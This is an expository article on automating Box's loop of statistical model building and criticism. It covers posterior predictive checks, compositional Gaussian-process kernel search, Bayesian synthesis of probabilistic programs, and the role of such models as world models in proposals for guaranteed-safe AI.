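# Automating Box's loop of model building and criticism with language models

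## Box's loop, probabilistic programs and world models for safety

Box's loop is a statistical procedure in which an analyst builds a model of how some data came about, fits it, looks for ways in which it disagrees with the data, revises it and repeats the process. It is named after George Box, a statistician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who described scientific work in these terms from the 1950s onwards. For decades people ran the loop by hand. By the mid-2000s researchers had begun to automate the search for models, and since 2024 they have used language models (AI systems that generate text and code) to propose, criticise and rewrite statistical models. One line of AI safety research needs a trustworthy mathematical model of the surroundings in which an AI system acts, and an automated loop is one way to build such a model.

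### The four steps

In *Statistics for Discovery*, Box traces his picture of the cycle to a 1955 paper with Youle that depicts the growth of knowledge as a saw-tooth line. Induction leads from data to a tentative model, deduction leads from the model to a prediction of what further data should look like, and comparing that prediction with the new data starts the next tooth. *A useful method for model-building II* (Hunter and Jaworski, 1986) cites Box and William Hunter's 1962 paper, "A Useful Method of Model Building", for the practical demand that a check should help locate the source of a misfit as well as detect it, so that researchers know what to change. A score alone does not help them locate the source.

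In *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat*, Blei (2014) called the cycle "Box's loop" and distinguished its tasks. Building a model means writing down assumptions as a probability distribution over observed quantities and the hidden quantities behind them. Fitting, which Blei calls inference, means computing what the data imply about the hidden quantities. In the criticism step, the analyst compares the fitted model's predictions with the data in whatever respects matter for the task. The analyst then revises the assumptions that the criticism cast doubt on. The cycle ends when the analyst is satisfied enough with the model to use it.

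Blei adapted the scheme from papers that Box published between 1962 and 1980, especially one from 1976, but left out the design of the next experiment, which was part of Box's cycle. In Blei's diagram the data are a fixed input, so the loop can discard a bad assumption only if the existing data happen to expose it. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, complained about the habit of treating an investigation as static, with one dataset examined repeatedly. He thought that ten competent teams with different starting ideas could well reach similar conclusions, because each would change its beliefs, its methods and sometimes its aims as it went.

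Model building is messier in practice than the diagram of Box's loop. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, include model comparison in the work and expect an analyst to fit a series of models, some of them hopeless because of a poor prior or a programming error. Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, had listed much the same stages. *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis* (2024) gives two reasons why analysts have to go back a step. A check may reveal misspecification, a mismatch between a model's assumptions and the process that produced the data, or the model may be so complex that the numerical fitting runs into problems. An automated system has to tell these apart, which is difficult because a computational problem can itself be a symptom of a problem with the model, as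 Gelman and colleagues show with a model of planetary motion.

### The quantities involved

Suppose an engineer records the number of faults in a machine on each of fifty days. Let $y$ be the whole record and $\theta$ the model's unknown quantities. In the simplest model, faults arrive independently at a constant rate, so each day's count follows a Poisson distribution and $\theta$ is the average number of faults per day.

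The *prior*, $p(\theta)$, states how plausible each rate is before anyone looks at the record. The *likelihood*, $p(y\mid\theta)$, is the probability of the record if the rate were $\theta$. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the plausibility of each rate in the light of the record:

$$p(\theta\mid y)=\frac{p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)}{p(y)}$$

Forecasts come from the *posterior predictive distribution*, which is the probability of new data $\tilde y$, averaged over all the rates in proportion to their posterior plausibility:

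$$p(\tilde y\mid y)=\int p(\tilde y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta$$

The denominator in Bayes' rule has a use of its own. It is the *marginal likelihood*, also called the evidence, and it is the probability (or, for continuous data, the density) that the model gives to the record after averaging over the prior:

$$p(y)=\int p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The blog post *(This is not by Andrew)* (2017) treats the prior and likelihood together as a generator of datasets. The marginal likelihood is the generator's density at the observed dataset. An "improper" prior, whose total probability is infinite, can't generate datasets, so marginal likelihoods computed from it can't be used to compare models. Proper priors also need care. For a fault record with a mean of 4 per day and an exponential prior on the rate, raising the prior's mean from 10 to 1,000 cuts the marginal likelihood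 by a factor of about 67 but barely changes the posterior.

The *held-out log score* depends much less on such choices. It is the average log probability (or density) that the fitted model gives to $K$ observations which the analyst kept out of the fitting:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(\tilde y_k\mid y)$$

Higher scores are better, though some papers report the negative of the score. When data are scarce, the analyst can refit the model without each observation in turn, or approximate the refitting, and combine the results. *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024), which presented the first language-model version of the loop, used both kinds of score to rank candidates.

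### Why the posterior cannot vouch for the model

Box set out the theory behind the criticism step in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). A model, prior included, is a joint distribution over data and unknowns, and it splits into two factors:

$$p(y,\theta)=p(\theta\mid y)\,p(y)$$

The posterior factor is for estimation, and the predictive factor, $p(y)$, is for criticism. Box insisted that the posterior gives no information about whether the model is adequate. Blei makes the same point about clustering, since a model that sorts data into four groups will return four groups for any data.

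Box illustrated the split with an example of ten trials with an unknown chance of success. The prior is centred on 0.2 and carries about as much weight as twenty earlier trials. The model gives three successes a probability of about 0.17, so that result would not be surprising. It gives eight or more successes a probability of only about 0.0013. But if eight trials do succeed, Bayes' rule still returns an ordinary-looking posterior with a mean of 0.4, and an analyst who looked only at the posterior would see nothing wrong.

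Box proposed calculating how often data generated by the model would be as improbable as the real data, either as a whole or in some chosen feature. Such a feature is called a test statistic, which is a number computed from a dataset, such as its variance. He held that this reasoning has to be frequentist, meaning based on how often a result would occur under repeated sampling. Bayes' rule can compare the models on a list, but it can't reveal that all of them are bad. In *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, Bailey and Box (1980) concluded that an analyst should use the posterior only after the predictive checks have failed to discredit the model.

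Box simulated data from the model before fitting it to the real data. In a posterior predictive check, now a common technique, the analyst simulates datasets from the fitted model and compares a test statistic on the real data with its values on the simulated datasets.

### Probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program is code that states how data might arise at random, and from which software can infer the unknown quantities. The steady-rate model of the fault record takes three lines (the notation here is generic):

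```
rate ~ Exponential(mean = 10)
for each day d:
    faults[d] ~ Poisson(rate)
```

When run forwards, the program generates a rate and then fifty counts. To fit it, the analyst supplies the real counts, and inference software works backwards to the rates that could plausibly have produced them. Li and colleagues use PyMC for this, a Python library that picks a suitable sampling algorithm and draws values from the posterior. The language model that wrote the program is not involved in the calculation.

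Automation depends on this division of labour. In the past, a statistician who changed a model often had to work out a new fitting algorithm too, so every turn of the loop needed an expert. With a general inference engine, a new candidate model is just a new piece of text, which a language model can write. Every candidate also yields the same kinds of output (posterior samples, simulated datasets, a score), so the same routine can check very different models.

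The engine can still fail on a particular program, and the division does not supply good ideas. Gelman and colleagues observe that analysts nearly always start by adapting an earlier model, and that a computer analyzing data automatically would also need a stock of templates. The older and newer automated systems differ mainly in where these templates come from. Designers of the older systems specified the building blocks by hand, while the newer systems draw on what a language model learned from its training text.

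### One turn of the loop by hand

Suppose the fifty daily counts have a mean of 4 and a variance of 12. Fitting the steady-rate program gives a posterior for the rate with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.28. This looks reassuringly precise, but a Poisson model's posterior depends on the counts only through their total, here 200 faults, so fifty days with exactly four faults each would give an identical posterior.

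To criticize the model, the engineer needs a statistic that the fitting did not use. The ratio of variance to mean is a natural choice, because the two are equal in a Poisson distribution. The engineer draws a rate from the posterior, simulates fifty counts, computes the ratio, and repeats this a few thousand times. The simulated ratios cluster around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.2 (roughly $\sqrt{2/49}$). The ratio in the real data is 3, ten standard deviations away, so the engineer rejects the steady-rate model.

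The check also meets Hunter's demand, because the direction of the misfit suggests a cause. Too much variance means that some days are worse than others. So let each day have its own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean $m$ and shape $r$:

```
for each day d:
    rate[d] ~ Gamma(mean = m, shape = r)
    faults[d] ~ Poisson(rate[d])
```

The counts then follow a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is $m+m^2/r$. With $m=4$, a variance of 12 requires $4+16/r=12$, so $r=2$.

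Running the variance check again would prove little, since the engineer chose $r$ to pass it. Other features of the data give a fairer test. Over fifty days, the Poisson model predicts about 0.9 days without any fault and 0.05 days with twelve or more, while the negative binomial predicts 5.6 and 1.9. The engineer can compare these predictions with the observed counts, and can also test both models on new data. The revised model scores worse than the old one on a day with four faults (a log probability of −2.21 against −1.63) but far better on a day with twelve (−4.50 against −7.35). A held-out log score adds up many such small losses and occasional large gains.

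A model that passes all these checks may still be wrong about the mechanism. A machine that switches at random between a good state averaging 1.2 faults a day and a bad state averaging 6.8 also has a mean of 4 and a variance of 12. The checks so far also ignore the order of the days. The revised program draws each day's rate independently, so it is misspecified if bad days come in spells, and a histogram of daily counts can't reveal this.

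### What a safety guarantee would ask of such a model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of high-stakes AI systems should provide quantitative safety guarantees, each built from three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its environment. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* is a procedure that produces a checkable proof or bound that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

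The last condition matters a great deal, as the fault record can show. If an AI system runs the machine and the specification allows at most 60 faults a week, a verifier using the revised program as its world model could correctly prove that the chance of a breach in any given week is about 0.2%. But if the machine really has good and bad weeks, with one gamma-distributed rate lasting all seven days, the chance is about 7.5%, even though the distribution of faults on any single day is exactly the same. The proof would still be valid, but it would rest on a model that doesn't match the machine.

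Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will be imperfect and want safety guarantees to account for the models' uncertainty. In a simple case, the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, so a proof of safety over $n$ steps means the system is safe in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This bound is about 37% when $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and $n$ is 1,000. They also suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs when the environment is too complex for engineers to describe by hand, and they expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

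Critics dispute whether guarantees of this kind are attainable. Any such guarantee needs a defensible value for $\epsilon$, which the verifier cannot supply because it takes the world model as given. If an AI system built the world model using Box's loop, much of the evidence for that value will come from the loop's own checks. The guarantee then depends largely on whether those checks, run by an AI system, can justify relying on the model that passed them.

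## Searching a grammar of Gaussian process models: the Automatic Statistician

In the early 2010s a group at Cambridge and MIT automated much of Box's loop for one kind of problem, explaining how a measured quantity varies over time or with a few other inputs. *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search* (Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues, 2013) defined a restricted modelling language for curves, in which every sentence is a statistical model, and a procedure for searching it. A year later, *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2014) enlarged the language and added software that describes the chosen model in English. The paper presented the result as the beginnings of an "automatic statistician", and that name remained in use.

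### Gaussian processes and kernels

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in which the curve's heights at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Unlike a straight-line model, it has no formula with a few unknowns such as slope and intercept. An analyst specifies it mainly through its *kernel*, a function $k(x,x')$ that gives the covariance between the heights at $x$ and $x'$. If the covariance is large, a curve that is high at one input tends to be high at the other. By choosing a kernel, the analyst therefore chooses which curves are plausible before seeing any data.

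Three kernels do most of the work in what follows. Two of them depend only on the gap between the inputs, $d=x-x'$:

$$\text{SE}=\sigma^2 e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}\qquad\qquad \text{PER}=\sigma^2 e^{-2\sin^2(\pi d/p)/\ell^2}$$

The third depends on where the inputs lie relative to a fixed point $c$:

$$\text{LIN}=\sigma^2(x-c)(x'-c)$$

The squared exponential kernel (SE) produces smooth curves. The correlation between heights is 0.61 when they are one lengthscale $\ell$ apart and 0.01 when they are three lengthscales apart. An SE model can therefore fill gaps in a record quite well, but its forecasts return to the average soon after the data end. Under the periodic kernel (PER), heights exactly one period $p$ apart have a correlation of 1, so the curve repeats forever. The linear kernel (LIN) produces straight lines that pass through zero at $c$.

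### What adding and multiplying do

Not every function of two inputs can be a kernel. Any weighted sum of the curve's heights has to have a variance of at least zero, which means that

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}c_i c_j\,k(x_i,x_j)\ge 0$$

for all inputs and all weights. The covariance of an actual random curve always meets this condition, and that gives a quick proof that sums and products of kernels are kernels. Take two independent random curves $f_1$ and $f_2$ with mean zero and kernels $k_1$ and $k_2$. The covariance of their sum is $k_1+k_2$. Their product, $g=f_1f_2$, has the covariance

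$$\mathbb{E}[g(x)\,g(x')]=\mathbb{E}[f_1(x)f_1(x')]\;\mathbb{E}[f_2(x)f_2(x')]$$

because the expectation splits into two factors when the curves are independent. The factors are $k_1$ and $k_2$, so the covariance is $k_1\times k_2$. The multiplied curve is not itself Gaussian, but a Gaussian process with the same covariance exists, and that is all the method needs.

Adding kernels gives a sum of separate curves, such as a trend and a yearly cycle. *The Kernel Cookbook*, an online guide, compares multiplying kernels to a logical AND, because the product is high only where both kernels are high. For example, PER × SE gives a cycle whose shape drifts, because cycles far apart in time are no longer alike.

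Multiplying a kernel by LIN changes the size of the swings. If $f$ has kernel $k$, the curve $(x-c)f(x)$ has kernel $(x-c)\,k(x,x')\,(x'-c)$, which is LIN × $k$ up to a constant. Its typical size grows in proportion to the distance from $c$, so PER × LIN describes a cycle of growing amplitude. If $c$ lies ten years before the record starts, the swings are twice as large after ten years of data as at the start.

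### The search

Compositional kernel search starts by fitting each base kernel on its own to each input. Duvenaud and colleagues used SE, PER, LIN and a fourth kernel, the rational quadratic (RQ), which mixes smooth variation at many lengthscales. The procedure then takes the best-scoring kernel and generates every variant that one of three operators can reach:

- add any base kernel to any subexpression;
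- multiply any subexpression by any base kernel;
- swap any base kernel for another.

For each variant, the software fits the kernel's parameters, such as its lengthscales and periods, by maximising the probability of the data. The optimiser can get stuck at local optima, and a period of two years is often one when the data have a yearly cycle. The software therefore starts each variant from its parent's fitted values and tries several random starting values for the new parameters only.

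For a given kernel with given parameters, the log probability density of $n$ observations $y$ has an exact formula:

$$\log p(y)=-\tfrac12\log\det(K+\sigma_n^2 I)-\tfrac12\,y^\top(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi$$

$K$ is the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values for all pairs of inputs, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The determinant term penalises kernels that allow many different curves, and the next term penalises a poor fit.

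This quantity averages over curves but not over the kernel's parameters, which the software has tuned to the data. A full marginal likelihood would average over the parameters as well. That integral is intractable, so the search approximates it with the Bayesian information criterion. Lloyd and colleagues write it as

$$\text{BIC}(M)=-2\log p(D\mid M)+|M|\log n$$

where $D$ is the data, $|M|$ is the number of kernel parameters and lower values are better. An extra parameter has to make the data at least $\sqrt n$ times as probable to pay for itself. When Lloyd and colleagues tried the search without the penalty, it overfitted.

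The search is greedy, keeping only the best kernel variant from each round as the starting point for the next. Duvenaud and colleagues ran it for ten rounds.

### A few rounds on airline passengers

Both papers analyse a well-known series of monthly international airline passenger numbers from 1949 to 1960. It has 144 values, a rising trend and a summer peak that grows every year. The following rounds illustrate how the search could proceed. Every model includes measurement noise.

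In round one, LIN fits the rise but misses the peaks, while SE with a short lengthscale follows every wiggle. If SE scores best, there are eleven variants to fit in round two: four additions, four multiplications and three swaps. SE + PER does well because PER models the yearly cycle, so SE can have a longer lengthscale and follow the trend.

The cycle in SE + PER has a fixed size, so it is too big for 1949 and too small for 1960. Round three has about 30 variants, one of which multiplies PER by LIN to give SE + PER × LIN. If this change adds two parameters, it has to make the record at least 144 times as probable, which should be easy because the misfit is so obvious. In round four, which has about 49 variants, multiplying the cycle by SE lets the shape of the peak drift over the years.

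Duvenaud and colleagues show a real progression of this kind for monthly carbon dioxide readings from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. A single smooth kernel interpolated well but extrapolated badly. Forecasts improved once the search added a periodic component, and by the third round the model captured most of the relevant structure. The final model had a long-term trend, a yearly cycle and medium-term deviations, the same components Rasmussen and Williams had chosen by hand for their 2006 textbook.

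The search mostly omits the criticism step of Box's loop. It doesn't need to locate the source of a misfit, because it tries every change the operators allow and keeps the one that scores best. This works as long as the right change is among those the operators allow.

### What the grammar leaves out and what the search misses

Duvenaud and colleagues also ran the search on annual solar irradiance from 1610 to 2011, which has a cycle of about 11 years and a flat stretch from 1645 to 1715, the Maunder minimum, when sunspots almost disappeared. No kernel in their grammar could express the flat stretch concisely, and the procedure had no way to add one that could. The search still picked up the cycle, and the model's uncertainty grew quickly beyond the data, so it failed fairly gracefully.

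People added it. Lloyd and colleagues introduced a changepoint operator, which fades from one kernel to another using an S-shaped function $s(x)$ that runs between 1 and 0:

$$\text{CP}(k_1,k_2)=s(x)\,k_1(x,x')\,s(x')+(1-s(x))\,k_2(x,x')\,(1-s(x'))$$

With this operator and a similar one for temporary changes, the new search isolated the flat period and dated it from 1643 to 1716. Between the two papers, people had noticed that the whole family of models was inadequate and extended it, so the important iteration of Box's loop took place outside the software.

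The airline results also depend on the grammar. A conference presentation by Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues splits the 2013 model into SE × LIN + SE × LIN × PER + SE × LIN × RQ, in which the medium-term deviations grow over time. The 2014 grammar includes white noise (WN), independent noise at each point, as a building block. Its airline model is LIN + SE × PER × LIN + SE + WN × LIN, in which the deviations stay the same size and the noise grows. An analyst would describe the airline business differently under each model, even though both were fitted to the same data.

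Greedy search can also miss a structure that helps only after several changes. If an output depends on three inputs only through their three-way interaction, no one or two of them predict anything, so the first two rounds give no evidence for keeping the right pair. Lloyd and colleagues added operators that delete or collapse parts of a kernel, which lets the search undo earlier choices. They chose these operators from experience with the paths the search typically took, and conceded that the additions were "currently not rigorously justified". Later systems sampled many kernels from a posterior distribution instead of searching greedily for one.

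Duvenaud and colleagues tested whether the search could recover known kernels by generating 300 noisy points from each of seven. With a signal ten times as strong as the noise, it found all the relevant structure in six cases, but returned only SE for data from SE + RQ. When signal and noise were equally strong, it returned SE × PER for that same kernel, adding periodic structure that the true kernel lacked. With noise ten times as strong as the signal, it mostly returned a single base kernel, and in two cases found nothing better than pure noise, which is reasonable when data are poor. The tests favoured the search because the true kernel was always in the grammar.

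### From a kernel to a written report

Lloyd and colleagues' software writes its reports by rule, with no language model involved. It first multiplies out all the brackets, so that the kernel becomes a sum of products. A sum of kernels corresponds to a sum of curves, so each product can have its own description. The software also simplifies: SE × SE is another SE, for example, and WN × SE is just WN. One of Lloyd and colleagues' examples is

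$$\text{SE}\times(\text{WN}\times\text{LIN}+\text{CP}(\text{C},\text{PER}))\;\longrightarrow\;\text{WN}\times\text{LIN}+\text{SE}\times\boldsymbol{\sigma}+\text{SE}\times\text{PER}\times\bar{\boldsymbol{\sigma}}$$

where C is a constant kernel and $\boldsymbol\sigma$ and $\bar{\boldsymbol\sigma}$ switch a component off or on at the changepoint.

Within each product, one factor supplies the noun and the others supply modifiers:

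| Factor | As the noun | As a modifier |
|---|---|---|
| PER | periodic function | modulated by a periodic function |
| SE | smooth function | whose shape changes smoothly |
| WN | uncorrelated noise | (none) |
| LIN | linear function | with linearly varying amplitude |
| $\boldsymbol\sigma$ | (none) | which applies until / from a date |

PER is always the noun if it is present. The software then fills in fitted values and makes a few refinements, such as turning SE × PER into "an approximately periodic function". It describes the airline term SE × PER × LIN as an approximately periodic function with a period of 1.0 years and linearly increasing amplitude.

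The report orders the components by how much each reduces the error in cross-validation, where the software repeatedly predicts data it left out of the fit. For the airline series, the linear trend alone explains 85.4% of the variation, and adding the cycle brings this to 98.5%. The average cross-validated error falls from 34.0 to 12.4 with the cycle and to 9.1 with the smooth deviations. Adding the growing noise leaves the error at 9.1. This is little evidence about whether the noise really grows, because independent noise can't improve a point forecast, only the stated uncertainty around it.

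Lloyd and colleagues changed parts of the grammar to make the reports readable. They removed RQ because it could combine a slow trend and fast wobbles in one component that was hard to describe. They also removed the hidden constants from PER and LIN, since (PER + C) × (LIN + C) multiplies out into four different curves. They used their own judgement to choose the wording and the refinements. The sentences describe the fitted kernel, so their accuracy depends on how well the kernel describes the data. If the search had settled on SE × PER for data with no cycle, the report would still have described one in fluent prose.

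### Forecasts on thirteen series

Lloyd and colleagues tested forecasting on 13 real time series. They fitted each method to the first 90% of a series, predicted the rest, and divided each method's root mean squared error by the lowest error any method achieved on that series, so the best method scores 1. The medians below are calculated from the values they list for each series.

| Method | Median | Worst |
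|---|---|---|
| Kernel search, tuned for accuracy | 1.07 | 3.10 |
| Kernel search, tuned for readable models | 1.45 | 4.00 |
| Spectral kernels (sums of SE × cosine) | 1.54 | 11.04 |
| Trend, cycle and irregular parts | 1.80 | 3.12 |
| Weighted sum of smooth kernels | 1.85 | 4.73 |
| Eureqa (searches for explicit equations) | 2.23 | 493.30 |
| Changepoint models | 2.25 | 5.83 |
| Single SE kernel | 2.85 | 32.21 |
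| Linear regression | 3.19 | 28.76 |

The accuracy version had the lowest error, or tied for it, on five series, and its median error was clearly the lowest. But on three series its error was about three times the lowest, and on another, plain linear regression had less than half its error. The readable version had a higher median error, so it gave up some accuracy to produce a description that people can follow.

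Lloyd and colleagues left out of the comparison models that predict a series from its own past values, including the kind that Box developed with Gwilym Jenkins, because they wanted to compare only regression methods. The table therefore doesn't show whether the search beats what a working forecaster would have used. The search still became a reference point for later systems, and Li and colleagues compared their language-model version of the loop with it.

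### The cost of exact scores

Computing $\log p(y)$ requires the determinant and inverse of an $n\times n$ matrix, and the time for both grows as $n^3$. Doubling the data makes the calculation take eight times as long, and the search repeats it many times for every variant. Kim and Teh (2018), in *Scaling up the Automatic Statistician*, timed the exact search on 9,568 observations from a power plant. The first two rounds took 94.7 hours.

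Their replacement, Scalable Kernel Composition, reduces the computing time to about $n^2$ by calculating lower and upper bounds on the score. It picks $m$ representative data points, with $m$ much smaller than $n$, and uses them to build an approximation $\hat K$ of the full matrix that is faster to compute with. An existing method uses this approximation to calculate the lower bound in time proportional to $nm^2$. An accurate approximation usually needs $m$ to grow roughly as $\sqrt n$, so this takes about $n^2$ time in practice.

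The upper bound was new. Putting $\hat K$ into the determinant term can only raise it. For the term that measures fit, Kim and Teh use the fact that for any vector $\alpha$,

$$-\tfrac12\,y^\top(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\alpha^\top(K+\sigma_n^2 I)\,\alpha-\alpha^\top y$$

The two sides are equal when $\alpha=(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y$. A standard iterative method gets close to that value in a few steps, each taking time proportional to $n^2$.

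Every kernel now has an interval for its score. The search expands the leading kernel and others whose intervals overlap the leader's, up to a set limit, which can make it a little less greedy than the original. On the power plant data, two rounds took 2.6 hours with 160 representative points and 15 hours with 640.

Kim and Teh gave up the exact score, and with it some assurance about which kernel is best. They tune the parameters on the lower bound, so a kernel's interval may not contain the best score it could reach. They also dropped the operator that swaps one base kernel for another. On the solar data, their search chose the kernel that the exact search ranked second, and on the carbon dioxide data it chose the one ranked third. Both scored very close to the top-ranked kernel. On a concrete-strength dataset with eight inputs, their search chose a different kernel from the exact search,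 though the two kernels shared some additive parts.

Kim and Teh's method handled series that were too long for the exact search. In 38,070 hourly readings of electricity demand, it found a daily cycle and a weaker 174-day cycle. The exact search, run on a random sample of 2,560 points, failed to find even the daily cycle. A search that used only the lower bound missed the 174-day cycle. Kim and Teh said their method suits series of 10,000 to 100,000 observations and called anything larger a difficult open problem.

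Other researchers abandoned the round-by-round search. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable Compositional Kernel Learning for Gaussian Processes*, built a neural network whose layers alternate between weighted sums and products of base kernels. Every unit is itself a kernel, and ordinary gradient methods can train the network. It took 201 seconds on the airline data, compared with 6,147 for the original search. Tong, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Compositional Sparse Gaussian Processes with a Shrinkage Prior*, objected that the network's kernels are hard to interpret. They used a weighted sum of many candidate kernels, with a prior that pushes most of the weights towards zero, and reported accuracy similar to that of the earlier searches at five to twenty times the speed. In both methods, people still choose the base kernels.

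## Bayesian sampling of programs in a modelling language

The Automatic Statistician's greedy search ends with a single kernel, even when other kernels explain the data almost as well. In *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling*, Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2019) put a prior over all programs in a modelling language and sampled programs from the posterior. An analyst can use these samples to estimate the probability that a series has a yearly cycle.

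### A posterior over programs

Let $E$ be a program, including its numerical parameters, and let $X$ be the data. The posterior is

$$\text{Post}(E\mid X)=\frac{\text{Prior}(E)\,\text{Lik}(X\mid E)}{c_X},\qquad c_X=\sum_{E'}\text{Prior}(E')\,\text{Lik}(X\mid E')$$

This is the same rule as for the fault rate, with programs in place of rates. But the language has infinitely many programs, so the formula could fail to define a probability distribution. Saad and colleagues give three conditions that together rule this out:

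- The prior probabilities of all programs add up to 1.
- Each program's likelihood is a proper probability distribution over datasets.
- For any dataset, the likelihood has a finite upper limit across all programs, and at least one program gives it a likelihood above zero.

The first condition rules out a prior that gives every program the same probability, because infinitely many equal numbers can't add up to 1. Saad and colleagues say that an earlier system, PSKETCH, makes this mistake.

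The third condition matters for Gaussian processes, because a kernel without noise can give some datasets an unlimited probability density. Saad and colleagues therefore add white noise with a variance of 0.01 to every kernel. The density of $n$ observations then can't exceed $(2\pi\times0.01)^{-n/2}$. (Their appendix gives a bound without the $n$, which looks like a slip, but the limit is finite either way.)

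### A grammar as a prior

The time-series language has five base kernels (constant, WN, LIN, SE and PER) and three operators (addition, multiplication and changepoint). A probabilistic grammar generates programs from these. It picks each base kernel with probability 0.14, addition and multiplication with probability 0.135 each, and a changepoint with probability 0.03. Each operator combines two kernels, which the grammar generates in the same way. It draws the numerical parameters from an exponential distribution.

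A structure's prior probability is the product of the probabilities of these choices, so the prior favours simple programs. For example, LIN has a probability of 0.14, while LIN + PER has a probability of $0.135\times0.14\times0.14\approx0.0026$, which is 53 times smaller.

The process of expanding the grammar also has to stop. Each kernel has a 30% chance of being an operator with two kernels below it, so it produces 0.6 further kernels on average. Because this is less than 1, the process ends, and the average program has 1.75 base kernels. If the chance of an operator were above 50%, some programs would grow forever and the probabilities of the finite ones would add up to less than 1. Saad and colleagues use a general version of this test, in which the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the grammar must be below 1, and for this grammar it is 0.785.

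### Regrowing part of a program

No one can compute $c_X$ exactly, since it is a sum over every program in the language. Saad and colleagues avoid it with a Markov chain, a sequence of programs in which each is a random modification of the one before. The chain starts from a program drawn from the prior. Each step works on the program's syntax tree, which has operators at the branching points and base kernels and parameters below them:

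1. Pick a node of the tree at random, with equal probabilities.
2. Delete the node and everything below it.
3. Use the grammar to grow a random replacement, which gives a new program $E'$.
4. Move to $E'$ with probability $\alpha(E,E')$, and otherwise stay at $E$.

The acceptance probability is

$$\alpha(E,E')=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{|A_E|}{|A_{E'}|}\cdot\frac{\text{Lik}(X\mid E')}{\text{Lik}(X\mid E)}\right\}$$

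where $|A_E|$ is the number of nodes in the tree of $E$. The prior doesn't appear because the grammar already proposes replacements in proportion to their prior probability. The ratio of node counts corrects for the lower chance of picking any particular node in a larger tree.

For example, LIN has two nodes (the kernel and its parameter) and LIN + PER has six. If the larger program makes the data twice as probable, the chain accepts the move from LIN to LIN + PER with probability $\tfrac26\times2=\tfrac23$. If it makes the data 100 times as probable, the chain always accepts the move, and accepts the reverse move with probability $\tfrac62\times\tfrac1{100}=3\%$. Because the chain sometimes moves to a program that fits worse, it can leave a local optimum where a greedy search would stop.

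### What the soundness theorem proves

Saad and colleagues prove that if the current program is a draw from the posterior, the program this step produces is too. They also prove that the chain can reach any program with a nonzero likelihood, because a step can always pick the root of the tree and regrow everything, and that the chain can stay where it is, so it doesn't get locked into a fixed cycle. A standard theorem about Markov chains then implies that the probability that the chain is at program $E$ after $n$ steps approaches $\text{Post}(E\mid X)$ as $n$ grows, whichever program it started from.

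The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Regrowing from the root guarantees that the chain can reach every program, but a particular structure with seven base kernels joined by six additions or multiplications has a prior probability of about $6\times10^{-12}$, so in practice the chain has to reach it through smaller programs that also fit reasonably well. Saad and colleagues ran 2,000 steps on each of seven series and tracked the probability of held-out data. It levelled off after about 10 seconds on series of 150 and 180 observations and after about 1,000 seconds on series of 240 and 400. On a temperature series with 1,000 observations, it was still improving when the run ended. A plateau is only weak evidence of convergence, because a stuck chain also produces one.

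The theorem also doesn't address whether the language contains an adequate model. Box pointed out that a posterior can't show that every candidate is bad, and this remains true when the candidates are all the programs in a language. The theorem would also hold for a grammar with no changepoint operator.

### The probability that a series has a cycle

To estimate the probability of some property, the software counts how many of the $n$ sampled programs have it:

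$$\Pr(\text{property}\mid X)\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[E_i\text{ has the property}]$$

For the airline series, Saad and colleagues drew 60 programs. A linear kernel appeared in 95% of them, a periodic kernel in 95% and a changepoint in 22%. With 60 independent draws, the sampling error on the changepoint figure is about five percentage points. They also tested five real series and a flat line, counting a structure as present if its probability was above 50%. The results matched their own description of each series.

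To forecast, the software translates each sampled program into Venture, a general probabilistic programming language, and runs it. Saad and colleagues compared its forecast errors with those of five other methods on seven series. The table gives root mean squared errors, divided by the lowest error on each series.

| Series | Sampled programs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.00 | 1.30 (linear regression) |
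| Airline passengers | 1.00 | 1.32 (ARIMA) |
| Call centre | 1.00 | 2.26 (hidden Markov model) |
| Mauna Loa | 1.00 | 1.09 (ARIMA) |
| Radio sales | 1.00 | 1.19 (hidden Markov model) |
| Solar | 1.47 | 1.00 (ARIMA) |
| Wheat | 1.50 | 1.00 (linear regression) |

This test is fairer than the one by Lloyd and colleagues because it includes ARIMA, the Box–Jenkins type of model they left out. The sampled programs did best on five series. Saad and colleagues call them competitive on the other two, which overstates the result on wheat, where they came fifth of six. The comparison didn't include greedy kernel search, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from sampling.

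### A language for tables

The second language describes tables with many columns. A program divides the columns into blocks, and within each block it divides the rows into clusters. Each cluster has a weight and a normal, Poisson or categorical distribution for every column in the block. Columns in different blocks are independent, but those in the same block can be related in complicated ways, because knowing one value in a row changes the probability that the row belongs to each cluster.

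A context-free grammar can't express the rule that each column belongs to exactly one block, so Saad and colleagues wrote a separate prior and separate moves for this language. A move might shift a column to another block or create a new cluster.

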